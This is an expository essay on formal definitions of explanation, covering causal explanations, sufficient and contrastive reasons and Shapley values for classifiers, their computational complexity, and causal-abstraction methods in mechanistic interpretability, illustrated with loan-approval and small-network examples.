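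McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, compared the two versions on standard examples. In one, lightning alone can start a fire, while a match also needs spilled benzine. The explainee knows that lightning struck, and that if anyone dropped a match, there was benzine as well. Under the original conditions, "lightning struck and nobody dropped a match" counts as an explanation of the fire. This is a little unfair to the 2005 paper, because McAreavey and Liu combine its conditions with the 2015 definition of cause. Under the 2005 definition, lightning alone satisfies EX2, so EX3 rules out the explanation that adds the match. But Miller had used the same combination in the definition that McAreavey and Liu set out to repair, so the flaw does affect published work.

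The revised version also has trouble with this fire. A match without benzine does nothing, but the definition still counts "someone dropped a match" as an explanation on its own, because the explainee could deduce that there was benzine. McAreavey and Liu report Borner's objection that this assumes people deduce everything that follows from what they know, so real people would get "riddles" instead of explanations. Borner's own definition lets an explanation omit only what the explainee is already certain of, so it has to mention both the match and the benzine.

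Assuming perfect deduction causes even more trouble in mathematics. Halpern asks why 4373 is the sum of two squares. One answer is that 4373 = 62² + 23². A better one, for those who know Fermat's theorem, is that 4373 is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and every such prime is the sum of two squares. Hempel's deductive account handles this well, since the answer is a law plus two facts, but the causal definition cannot, because mathematical truths hold in every causal model and the explainee therefore counts as knowing them all. Halpern fixes this by letting *K* include impossible models, such as one where 4373 is not prime.

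Planning also needs a remedy of this kind. A planning model mathematically determines whether a plan is optimal, so without a remedy, a user with the complete PDDL file would count as already knowing this and could not receive it as an explanation.

### Explanations that people can act on

Beckers asks whether a person could safely act on an explanation. In the paper's example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and customers with more than a million in savings rent a safety deposit box. Every customer with a box gets a loan, so a tool that only detects reliable patterns might give the box as a sufficient explanation, even though renting one would not help anybody get a loan.

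Causal sufficiency comes in several degrees, and the weaker ones can mislead. An applicant with an income of 50,000, a deposit of 25,000 and savings of 40,000 gets a loan. The income and deposit are weakly sufficient, meaning that setting them to these values and leaving everything else alone results in the loan. But if the bank gives the applicant that explanation and the applicant then spends 20,000 of the savings, the bank will turn the application down. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient, meaning that they secure the loan whatever happens to the other variables.

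Instead of insisting on direct sufficiency, Beckers adds a second part to the explanation, which lists the variables that nobody may interfere with if the explanation is to hold. The bank would say that this income and this deposit are enough, provided the applicant does not change their savings.

The same addition improves advice to people the bank has turned down. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 would need an income just over 100,000 if savings stayed the same. But a higher income also raises savings, so just over 85,000 is enough, provided the applicant does not spend the extra savings.

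Explanations based on sufficiency alone can still lead to bad advice. Suppose a short circuit starts a fire in an office, and the fire sets off sprinklers that put it out. Given working sprinklers, the fire is sufficient for the building to survive, which could suggest starting a fire to protect the building. Beckers does not count the fire as an actual cause of the building's survival, because having no fire would also have been sufficient, without relying on the sprinklers.

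Beckers also proves that the three kinds of sufficiency in the paper (the third is the one with the list of protected variables) are equivalent if no input to a model affects any other input. Many explanation tools assume this about their inputs, so the distinctions disappear for them. The distinctions still matter in the applicant's case, because savings depend on income.

### What people ask for

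Another way to judge these relations is to compare them with how people explain things. In a survey of more than 250 publications, Miller argues that AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller reports that people's explanations are contrastive, selective and social. People also find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and a statistical generalization doesn't satisfy them unless it comes with a causal explanation of the generalization itself. In an eye-tracking experiment that Miller cites, people who were judging whether one ball had caused a second ball to go through a gate looked along the path the second ball would have taken without the collision. This supports using counterfactuals in a definition, at least for simple physical events.

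Explanations are **contrastive** in that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the alternative, called the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) builds this into structural causal models. An explanation there pairs a cause of what happened with different values of the same variables that would have helped to cause the foil. Suppose a program classifies a picture as a bee and the user expected a fly. Having six legs is a cause of the answer "bee", but flies also have six legs, so the explanation leaves that out. The explanation is that the animal has a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly has no stinger and two wings.

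The pairs have the same faults as the definition they are built on. In the benzine fire example, McAreavey and Liu show that Miller's version allows the answer that the forest burned because nobody dropped a match, when somebody might have. They prove that, if the fact and foil cannot both be true, one can build a contrastive definition on an ordinary one and replace the ordinary one when it fails. Users also ask contrastive questions about plans.

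**Selective** means that people expect an explanation to give one or two causes out of a very large number. When a barn burns down because someone dropped a cigarette in the hay, nobody mentions oxygen, though it was just as necessary. EX4 would exclude oxygen because the explainee already knows about it. The philosopher Germund Hesslow excludes it by comparing the barn with other barns. In his test, a cause explains the fire only if the other barns would have burned with it and this one would not have burned without it. Oxygen fails because the other barns had it and did not burn. The test gives the same answer for everyone who compares the same barns, which helps a designer who cannot find out what each user knows.

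**Social** means that the explainer chooses what to say based on what it thinks the explainee believes. A definition with a set *K* partly captures this, since each accepted answer removes contexts from *K* and changes what can count as an explanation next. But a machine has to guess *K*, which Halpern and Pearl take as given.

### Answers in a context

In Bas van Fraassen's account, which Miller's 2018 paper summarizes, a why-question consists of a topic *P*, a contrast class *X* of alternatives, and a relation *R* of explanatory relevance. "Because *A*" answers the question if *P* is true, the other members of *X* are false, and *A* is true and stands in the relation *R* to the topic. Whether an answer is good depends partly on the contrast class. When a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied that banks were where the money was, which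 is a good answer to "why banks and not shops?" but a poor one to "why rob anything?".

This account accommodates all the answers about the robot's folded arm, because each belongs to a different question. The objection is that the account puts no limit on *R*, so almost any true statement can explain almost anything for a person with the right interests. If *R* holds between any two facts about the same day, then "because it is Tuesday" explains why the robot tucked its arm. An astrologer could likewise choose an *R* that suits astrology.

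Replying that the context fixes *R*, and that no sensible person asks about Tuesdays, assumes a criterion for sensible relations that the account does not provide. Halpern and Pearl also make explanation relative to a person, but they avoid the objection because they fix the relation as causation and let only *K* vary. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, call a theory thoroughly pragmatic only if some contextual element remains after everyone has made the context explicit. Halpern and Pearl's theory does not meet this condition, since two people who agree on the causal model and on *K* must agree on the explanations.

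### What a designer takes on

A designer who chooses deduction needs true general rules and a separate way to avoid explaining a flagpole's height by the length of its shadow. Planning models supply the rules, and classifiers can supply something similar called sufficient reasons, which are the smallest sets of input features that guarantee a decision. A designer who chooses probability has to estimate what users would have believed if the event had not happened, and needs a separate way to exclude facts that predict an event without explaining it, as a barometer reading predicts a storm. Under van Fraassen's account, the designer must write down a relevance relation and defend it, probably by appealing to causes or laws.

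Causation seems the best default for questions about events, but it requires a causal model, and Beckers admits that complete ones are notoriously hard to obtain. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends Halpern's revised definition beyond structural equations, which may help with systems not described by such equations. The designer must also decide what the model represents. A model of the bank's program can explain why the program refused a loan, but advice to the applicant needs a model of how income and savings affect each other in the world.

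For a planner, the causal variables can be parts of the planning model. Suppose an engineer deletes the precondition that the Fetch robot's arm must be tucked before it moves. The plan may still contain the tuck action, because the robot must also be crouched before moving, and the planner can achieve that with either tuck or crouch at a cost of 1. By the but-for test, the precondition therefore caused this particular tuck only if the planner would otherwise have picked crouch. It did cause every optimal plan to contain a tuck, since without it the robot could pick up the block, crouch, move and put the block down for the same total cost of 4. A designer who wants "it cannot drive with its arm out" to count as the explanation should define the explanandum as a fact about all the optimal plans, not just the one the planner returned.

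## Defining the explanation of a classifier's decision

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, as a bank's program might sort loan applications into approvals and refusals. However it was built, the bank's program computes a function from an applicant's features to a decision. A designer who wants to explain a decision by deduction therefore already has all the general rules, and one who wants to find its causes can change any input and run the program again.

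Suppose the program approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor, or if the applicant has a high income and no past default. Let *G*, *I* and *N* stand for "guarantor", "high income" and "no past default", each 1 if true and 0 if false. The rule is

*f*(*G*, *I*, *N*) = *G* ∨ (*I* ∧ *N*),

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". There are only eight possible applicants.

| Guarantor | High income | No past default | Decision |
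|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |

The applicant in the top row has all three features, gets the loan and asks why.

### Features that guarantee the decision

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, asked which features make all the others irrelevant. By their definition, a set *S* of features explains the decision *f*(*x*) if

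1. every input that agrees with *x* on the features in *S* gets the same decision, and
2. no smaller part of *S* meets condition 1.

Shih and colleagues call such a set a prime implicant explanation, after a term from logic. Darwiche and Hirth call it a sufficient reason in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), and Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues call it an abductive explanation in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020).

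The approval has two sufficient reasons, {guarantor} and {income, no default}. The set {guarantor, income} also guarantees approval, but it fails condition 2 because the guarantor alone is enough. A sufficient reason is "smallest" only in the sense that no feature can be left out of it, so {income, no default} counts even though {guarantor} is shorter. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) points out that without condition 2, the complete list of features would explain every decision.

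To find a sufficient reason, a program can start with all the features and try to drop them one at a time, keeping only those needed to guarantee the decision. It ends with {income, no default} if it tries to drop the guarantor first, and with {guarantor} if it tries income first. So the order, which the applicant never sees, determines which reason the bank gives.

This is close to Hempel and Oppenheim's account, since the decision follows from particular facts and a general rule. It avoids the flagpole problem with their account, because the explanans can contain only inputs and the explanandum is always the output. But the definition does not take the explainee into account. It treats both reasons alike, even if the applicant had forgotten about the guarantor and already knew the rest.

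The sufficient reasons for a decision can reveal a fault in the classifier even when the fault did not affect that decision. Suppose the law forbids banks to consider guarantors. The applicant would have got the loan without a guarantor, so this decision does not depend on the forbidden feature. But {guarantor} is one of its sufficient reasons, so the classifier approves anyone who has a guarantor. It refuses some people without one, and would have approved them if they had one. Darwiche and Hirth call a classifier biased if it can make decisions based on protected features, and they show that the sufficient reasons for an unbiased decision can sometimes prove that the classifier is biased.

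*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that correctness here means keeping the same output class. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the confidence score that many classifiers also produce. An applicant whose other features changed might still get the loan, but by a much narrower margin.

### Features whose change can flip the decision

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why not the other decision?" Ignatiev and colleagues define it as a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to give a different decision while all other features stay the same.

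No single change would reverse the approval. Without the guarantor, income and a clean record would still be enough, and if either of those were missing, the guarantor would still be enough. The contrastive explanations are therefore {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, no default}. If the three features are variables in a causal model and the bank's rule computes the decision from them, these two sets are also the actual causes of the approval under Halpern's 2015 definition. Each set is a joint cause, like the lightning and the match in the forest fire.

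Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to separate real images of handwritten digits from fakes made by a neural network, then listed the contrastive explanations of its decisions. In one real image, many of the pixels that could each change the decision on their own were at the edges. The neural network tended to leave a few grey pixels there, which real images rarely have, and the classifier had learned to use them to identify fakes.

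A contrastive explanation shows only that a change *can* flip the decision. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, give a stronger definition that guarantees the flip. Their example has the same form as the loan rule, under which the program refuses an applicant with a high income, a past default and no guarantor. The contrastive explanations are {guarantor} and {no default}. The first is safer advice, because finding a guarantor brings approval whatever happens to the other two features, while clearing the default brings it only if the income stays high. The stronger definition therefore adds the new values and a list of features that must not change, like the protected variables in Beckers's account. These additions do not affect which sets of features qualify.

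### Why each kind of explanation determines the other

A hitting set of a family of sets contains at least one member of each set. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the sufficient reasons of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

In the loan example, the contrastive explanations are {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, no default}. The set {guarantor} hits both, and so does {income, no default}, which has one member in each. The set {income} does not hit {guarantor, no default}, so it is not a sufficient reason.

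Each input that gets a different decision differs from the applicant on some set of features. The three refused rows of the table give {guarantor, income}, {guarantor, no default} and the set of all three features, and the minimal sets among these are the contrastive explanations. A set *S* guarantees the decision if and only if no refused input agrees with the applicant on all of *S*, which means that *S* includes at least one feature from every set of differences. Changing the features in a set *C* can flip the decision if and only if the features outside *C* do not guarantee it, which happens exactly when *C* contains at least one feature from every sufficient reason. Ignatiev and colleagues obtained the theorem from Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosis in the 1980s, which relates minimal conflicts in a set of statements to minimal repairs.

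It follows from the theorem that a feature that can flip the decision alone belongs to every sufficient reason. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) also states that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason if and only if it belongs to some contrastive explanation, so the same features matter under both definitions. Tools use the theorem to compute one family from the other. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), it is often faster to find the contrastive sets first and derive the shortest sufficient reason from them than to search for that reason directly.

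The theorem covers only the question "why not any other decision?". If a program sorts applicants into three classes and the user asks why it did not choose one particular other class, Ignatiev and colleagues can still compute contrastive explanations, but the duality no longer applies.

### Dividing the credit among the features

Many popular tools give each feature a score instead of selecting a set of features. The scores are usually based on the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Its supporters defend it with axioms about fairness.

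The players here are the features. To apply the formula, one first needs a value *v*(*S*) for each set *S* of features. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, describe a common choice. Fix the features in *S* at the applicant's values, draw the others at random, and measure how far the probability of approval rises above its level when all features are random:

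*v*(*S*) = Pr(approve | features in *S* fixed) − Pr(approve).

The Shapley value of feature *i*, when there are *n* features, is

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. This is the same as revealing the applicant's features in a random order and averaging how much the probability rises at the moment feature *i* appears.

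Let the three features be independent and let each be 1 with probability 1/2. The program approves five of the eight possible applicants, so the probability starts at 5/8. It rises to 1 once the guarantor is known. Income alone brings it to 3/4, and so does a clean record alone, while both together bring it to 1. There are six orders in which to reveal three features:

- The guarantor comes first in two orders and adds 3/8 each time. It comes second in two and adds 1/4 each time, and in the last two it comes third and adds nothing. The average is (3/4 + 1/2)/6 = 5/24.
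- Income comes first in two orders and adds 1/8 each time. It adds 1/4 in the order where it comes second after the clean record, and nothing in the other three. The average is (1/4 + 1/4)/6 = 1/12.
- The clean record gets 1/12 by the same calculation.

The scores add up to 3/8, which is 1 − 5/8, the whole rise in probability.

These numbers give different information from the sufficient reasons. A score of 5/24 shows the applicant that the guarantor contributed most, but not that the guarantor alone was enough. The two scores of 1/12 do not show that income and a clean record are enough together, or that neither is enough alone.

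The definitions can also seem to conflict. Suppose another applicant has a guarantor and a high income but also a past default. The only sufficient reason for this approval is {guarantor}, and income cannot affect the decision unless the default record also changes. But the same calculation gives income a score of 1/24, because a high income raises the chance of approval when the applicant's record is unknown. Both results are correct, but an applicant whose bank said "your income helped" would probably misunderstand.

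Shapley values also depend on the other applicants. If nine applicants in ten had a high income, the first applicant's income would score 1/60 and the clean record 7/60, although the rule and its sufficient reasons would be the same. A feature that almost everyone has gets a low score, much as people explaining a fire do not mention oxygen. This helps someone comparing applicants, but it confuses someone who wants to know what the program does.

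In practice the two approaches overlap somewhat. On 100 of the digit images, Ignatiev and colleagues compared the pixels in the smallest contrastive explanations with an equal number of top pixels from SHAP, a widely used tool based on Shapley values. The two lists shared about 40% of their pixels, although each contained on average only 60 of an image's 784.

### Long reasons and impossible applicants

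The most common complaint about sufficient reasons is their length. Shih and colleagues studied a classifier that guesses the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. One Republican's record had 30 sufficient reasons, and the shortest listed nine votes. Across all possible voting records, every reason contained between 9 and 13 votes. A list this long will not satisfy someone who expects one or two causes, as people usually do. Contrastive explanations are usually shorter. Ignatiev and colleagues examined six datasets in 2020, on which contrastive explanations averaged between 1.4 and 3.6 features, and many contained only one.

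Sufficient reasons are long because the guarantee allows no exceptions. The probabilistic version relaxes it. A set *S* is a δ-sufficient reason if

Pr(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* agrees with *x* on *S*) ≥ δ,

where *z* is a random input, and δ = 1 gives back the strict guarantee if every input has some chance of occurring. For the applicant with all three features and δ = 3/4, income alone is enough, because three quarters of applicants with a high income get a loan. Shih and colleagues point out that "anchors", from a popular explanation tool, are explanations of this kind.

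With the shorter reason, a refused applicant with a high income could fairly ask why the same income explains someone else's approval. The choice of δ also needs care, because at 5/8 or below the empty set qualifies, and the bank could explain the approval by saying that most applicants are approved.

Another objection is that the strict definition covers inputs that could never occur. Suppose the bank lowers the recorded income of anyone who has defaulted, so that no record shows both a high income and a past default. The reason {income, no default} then includes "no default" only to rule out a combination that cannot occur. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva list several versions of the definition that add such constraints as background knowledge. With this constraint, {income} becomes a sufficient reason. The duality still holds, since {guarantor, income} is then the only contrastive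 explanation and its minimal hitting sets are {guarantor} and {income}.

The constrained reason is shorter, but it omits the program's check for defaults. If the bank changed how it records incomes, the explanation would become false even though the program stayed the same. The shorter version may satisfy an applicant, but an auditor who wants to know what the program itself does should keep the impossible inputs.

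### What the explanations cost to compute

With three yes-or-no features, a table of eight rows covers every case. With 60, the table would have more than a billion billion rows, so it matters whether there is a method that doesn't need the whole table.

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. Computer scientists regard a problem as feasible if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's size. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, although anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. For coNP-complete problems, anyone can quickly check a "no" answer with a counterexample. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than both, and that #P-complete problems, which require counting solutions, are harder still.

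In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out the computational complexity of answering four questions for three types of model with yes-or-no features.

| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* features flip it? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
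| Is this set of features sufficient for it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With these features fixed, how many inputs get approval? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The third question is easy for linear models because a program can rank the features by how strongly each one pushes towards the decision and test the top *k*. No such ranking works for a decision tree, where a feature's importance depends on the branch. Finding *some* sufficient reason for a tree's decision is still easy, since a program can drop features one at a time using only the test in the second row, but finding the shortest one is hard. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can list all the contrastive explanations for a tree's decision in polynomial time,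 which is not true of the sufficient reasons.

The fourth question matters for Shapley values because the function *v* above is built from such counts. Wäldchen and colleagues note that computing Shapley values is #P-hard in general, although good approximations exist in some cases.

The probabilistic reasons, which were meant to be more practical, are harder to find. A program has to search through sets of features and estimate a probability for each set. Sampling makes the probabilities easy to estimate, but the search remains hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a set much closer in size to the minimum than the full list of features is.

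Dropping features one at a time no longer works reliably either, because adding a feature can lower the probability. For the applicant with a guarantor, a high income and a past default, fixing the income gives a 3/4 chance of approval, but fixing the default as well lowers it to 1/2. A program may therefore reach a set from which it can drop no single feature, although it could drop two together. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, report that finding even a minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard for decision trees, usually considered the easiest models to read.

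Bassan and colleagues' own results concern global explanations, which cover the program's behaviour over all inputs. In the strict sense, a global sufficient reason must be sufficient for every applicant, which for the loan rule requires all three features. The probabilistic version averages over applicants. If one applicant is drawn at random, and a second from those with the same answer about having a guarantor, the two get the same decision with probability 13/16, so {guarantor} is a global reason at δ = 0.8. This average probability never falls when more features are known, so dropping features one at a time again finds a minimal reason. Bassan and colleagues prove that a minimal global reason can be found in polynomial time even for a neural network, if the random inputs come from a fixed list of cases.

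These theorems describe worst cases, and programs can be much faster in practice. In their 2026 experiments, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva explained 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets on a laptop. Strict sufficient reasons for tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many trees, took 1.5 seconds on average. The guaranteed version of the contrastive explanation took 2.1 seconds for the ensembles and 0.3 seconds for neural networks. The networks were tiny, with at most 1,121 adjustable numbers each. A rival definition, based on the account of counterfactuals by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, requires a list of all the closest inputs that get a different decision. Computing this list for the ensembles hit the five-minute limit in 428 cases.

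### Whether cost measures interpretability

Barceló and colleagues use their table to define interpretability. They call one class of models more interpretable than another for a given question if the question belongs to a strictly lower complexity class for the first class of models. With this definition, they prove the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, except that counting is as hard for linear models as for networks. Under a standard assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, they also show that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36.

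The definition is attractive to an auditor because it replaces intuitive judgment with a theorem. But how it ranks models depends on the question asked. Finding short sufficient reasons is easier for linear models than for trees, while counting is easier for trees. The results from 2026 make the ranking even less consistent, since it is hard to find a minimal probabilistic reason for one decision of a tree but not to find a minimal global reason for a whole neural network.

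A theorem about a class of models also gives little information about any particular model in it. The tiny networks in the 2026 experiments were quick to explain, although their class has the worst entries in the table. Their sufficient reasons were long, however, averaging about 20 features against 9 for the tree ensembles on the same datasets, and readers probably care more about length than about a second of computing time. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) says that the field still lacks a rigorous account of which models can be explained efficiently, and under what conditions.

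The most serious problem with the definition is that it measures how much work a computer must do to find an explanation. A program can quickly find the shortest sufficient reason in a linear model with 10,000 features, but that reason may have thousands of entries, too many for a person to take in. Barceló and colleagues accept this. They present their work as comparing a formal notion with folk wisdom, and do not claim that theirs is the right definition of interpretability. The theorems do support the narrower claim that, for certain stated questions, explaining a tree takes less computation in the worst case than explaining a neural network. A vendor who cites the theorems should say which question the customer will ask.

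## Defining the explanation of a neural network's internal workings

Two neural networks can give the same answer to every input but calculate it differently. Their decisions then have the same sufficient reasons and Shapley values, because both are defined only in terms of which inputs lead to which outputs. Someone who wants to know how a network computes its answers needs another kind of explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to provide it by reverse-engineering networks into algorithms that people can follow.

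A neural network computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, and anyone who has the program can print all of them for a given input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that this printout is a formal proof that the network gives that output, but usually not a good explanation of it. A useful definition of an explanation has to state when a much shorter description still captures the same calculation.

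### Matching changes in an algorithm and a network

The most developed answer is causal abstraction, which treats both the network and the algorithm as structural causal models and compares what happens when someone intervenes on each. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduce it with a network that adds three numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, each from 0 to 9. A person might add the first two numbers and then add the third. As a causal model, this algorithm has an intermediate variable *S* = *x* + *y* and the output *S* + *z*. The hypothesis is that the network works in the same way, and that the activations (the numbers its neurons produce) at some location *L* hold the value of *S*. The test has two halves:

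- **In the algorithm**, start from the input (1, 2, 3), which gives 6. Then set *S* to the value it would have for the input (4, 5, 6), which is 9. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.
- **In the network**, run the input (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at *L*. Then run (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at *L* with the recorded ones. The output should again be 12.

Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs. If the outputs match for every pair, each change to *S* has an equivalent change at *L*. If the location that holds *z* also passes this test, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network.

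One matching pair proves very little. Suppose *L* holds a different sum, and the rest of the network adds whatever is missing. The table shows the output for (1, 2, 3) after a swap with each of two other inputs.

| What *L* holds | After a swap with (4, 5, 6) | After a swap with (5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 13 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 11 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 12 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 15 |

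The second swap distinguishes the three partial sums, but the first does not. These rival hypotheses are realistic, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests all four, and a fifth in which nothing has been added yet, on the layers of GPT-2 small, a language model that had been trained to add.

Swaps give better evidence than probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a value from a network's activations. A probe may find a value that the network never uses.

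In a harder case, Geiger and colleagues studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another when both contain many words like "every" and "not". A network built on the language model BERT got 88% of the test cases right, and an older type of network got 46%. Using the swaps, they found that the BERT network partly followed the step-by-step logic that had generated the correct answers, but they found no such structure in the other network.

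### How much the mapping may do

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the mapping between network and algorithm in general. They call it an alignment, and it has two parts:

- a sorting of the network's neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a group of leftovers that the explanation ignores
- for each variable of the algorithm, a function that translates the activations of its group into a value of that variable

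Together these give a function τ, which translates a state of the whole network into a state of the algorithm, and a function ω, which translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm *H* is a constructive abstraction of the network *N* if, for every intervention *i* that ω can translate,

τ(state of *N* after *i*) = state of *H* after ω(*i*).

In other words, changing the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's gives the same result as translating the change and making it in the algorithm. Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

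Sorting neurons into groups fails when a network spreads a value over several neurons. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, two neurons store two yes-or-no values in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, so neither neuron holds either value. Rotating the coordinates back separates the values. The definition therefore allows a reversible transformation of the activations before the sorting, and researchers commonly let a program learn a suitable rotation.

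The difficulty is deciding how complicated this translation is allowed to be. Suppose a layer of the adding network has different activations for each of the 1,000 inputs. A complicated enough translation could identify the input from the activations and then calculate *x* + *y* itself. The explanation would then describe the translation's arithmetic, which the network may not perform.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this problem is general. If any reversible translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, at least for swaps of the kind described above. The proof needs further assumptions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input and that the activations at each layer can still lead to any output.

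Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that cannot do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a complicated translation, this algorithm matched language models with random weights in 100% of swaps. With only linear translations, which include rotations, the match was near-perfect only for a fully trained model.

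Sutter and colleagues accept that the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and that it might work by memorizing. A defender of causal abstraction could raise this as an objection, but they measured accuracy on swaps that the translation had not seen in training. However, some algorithms did not fit in practice. In a task about whether pairs of objects are equal, an algorithm that just copies the first object stayed at about 50% accuracy with every translation they tried. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their translations.

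Most researchers allow only linear translations, which seems sensible but assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they sometimes don't. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Many explanations may satisfy even strict rules about the mapping. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. One can calculate XOR as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for them to search extensively for the ways it might be computing XOR.

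They searched in two directions. They first started from the network and listed its circuits, meaning parts of the network that can run alone, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each of these circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that passed every swap. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

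As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

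These counts overstate the problem a little, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two incompatible explanations. A user who only wants to know which algorithm the network runs may not care where it is, but still doesn't get a single answer, because both candidate algorithms passed. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation may not need to be unique. On a pragmatic view like van Fraassen's, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network, and several explanations can do that at once. Similarly, physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This reply works well when someone has stated the explanation's purpose and can test for it. It is less useful to an engineer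 who worries about unusual inputs, because explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on others. For those who want uniqueness, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out.

### Measuring an explanation by what it lets one prove

If an explanation only has to be useful, a definition can specify its purpose. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) chose the purpose of proving that a network is accurate. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

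Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks do it. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each item in the input contributes to the output. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the network copies the number that gets the most attention.

A proof here consists of a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights, together with an argument that the program is correct for any weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. At one extreme, the program checks all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. At the other extreme, a proof that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these:

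| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Use part of the account of the network | 95.31% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the whole account | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The last column measures understanding by counting the numbers one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right about the network's structure.

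Because of how these networks combine their inputs, the strategy in the middle row needs no separate check of an input with four different numbers if the network is right on all the simpler inputs made from that input's largest number, its last number and at most one of the others. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

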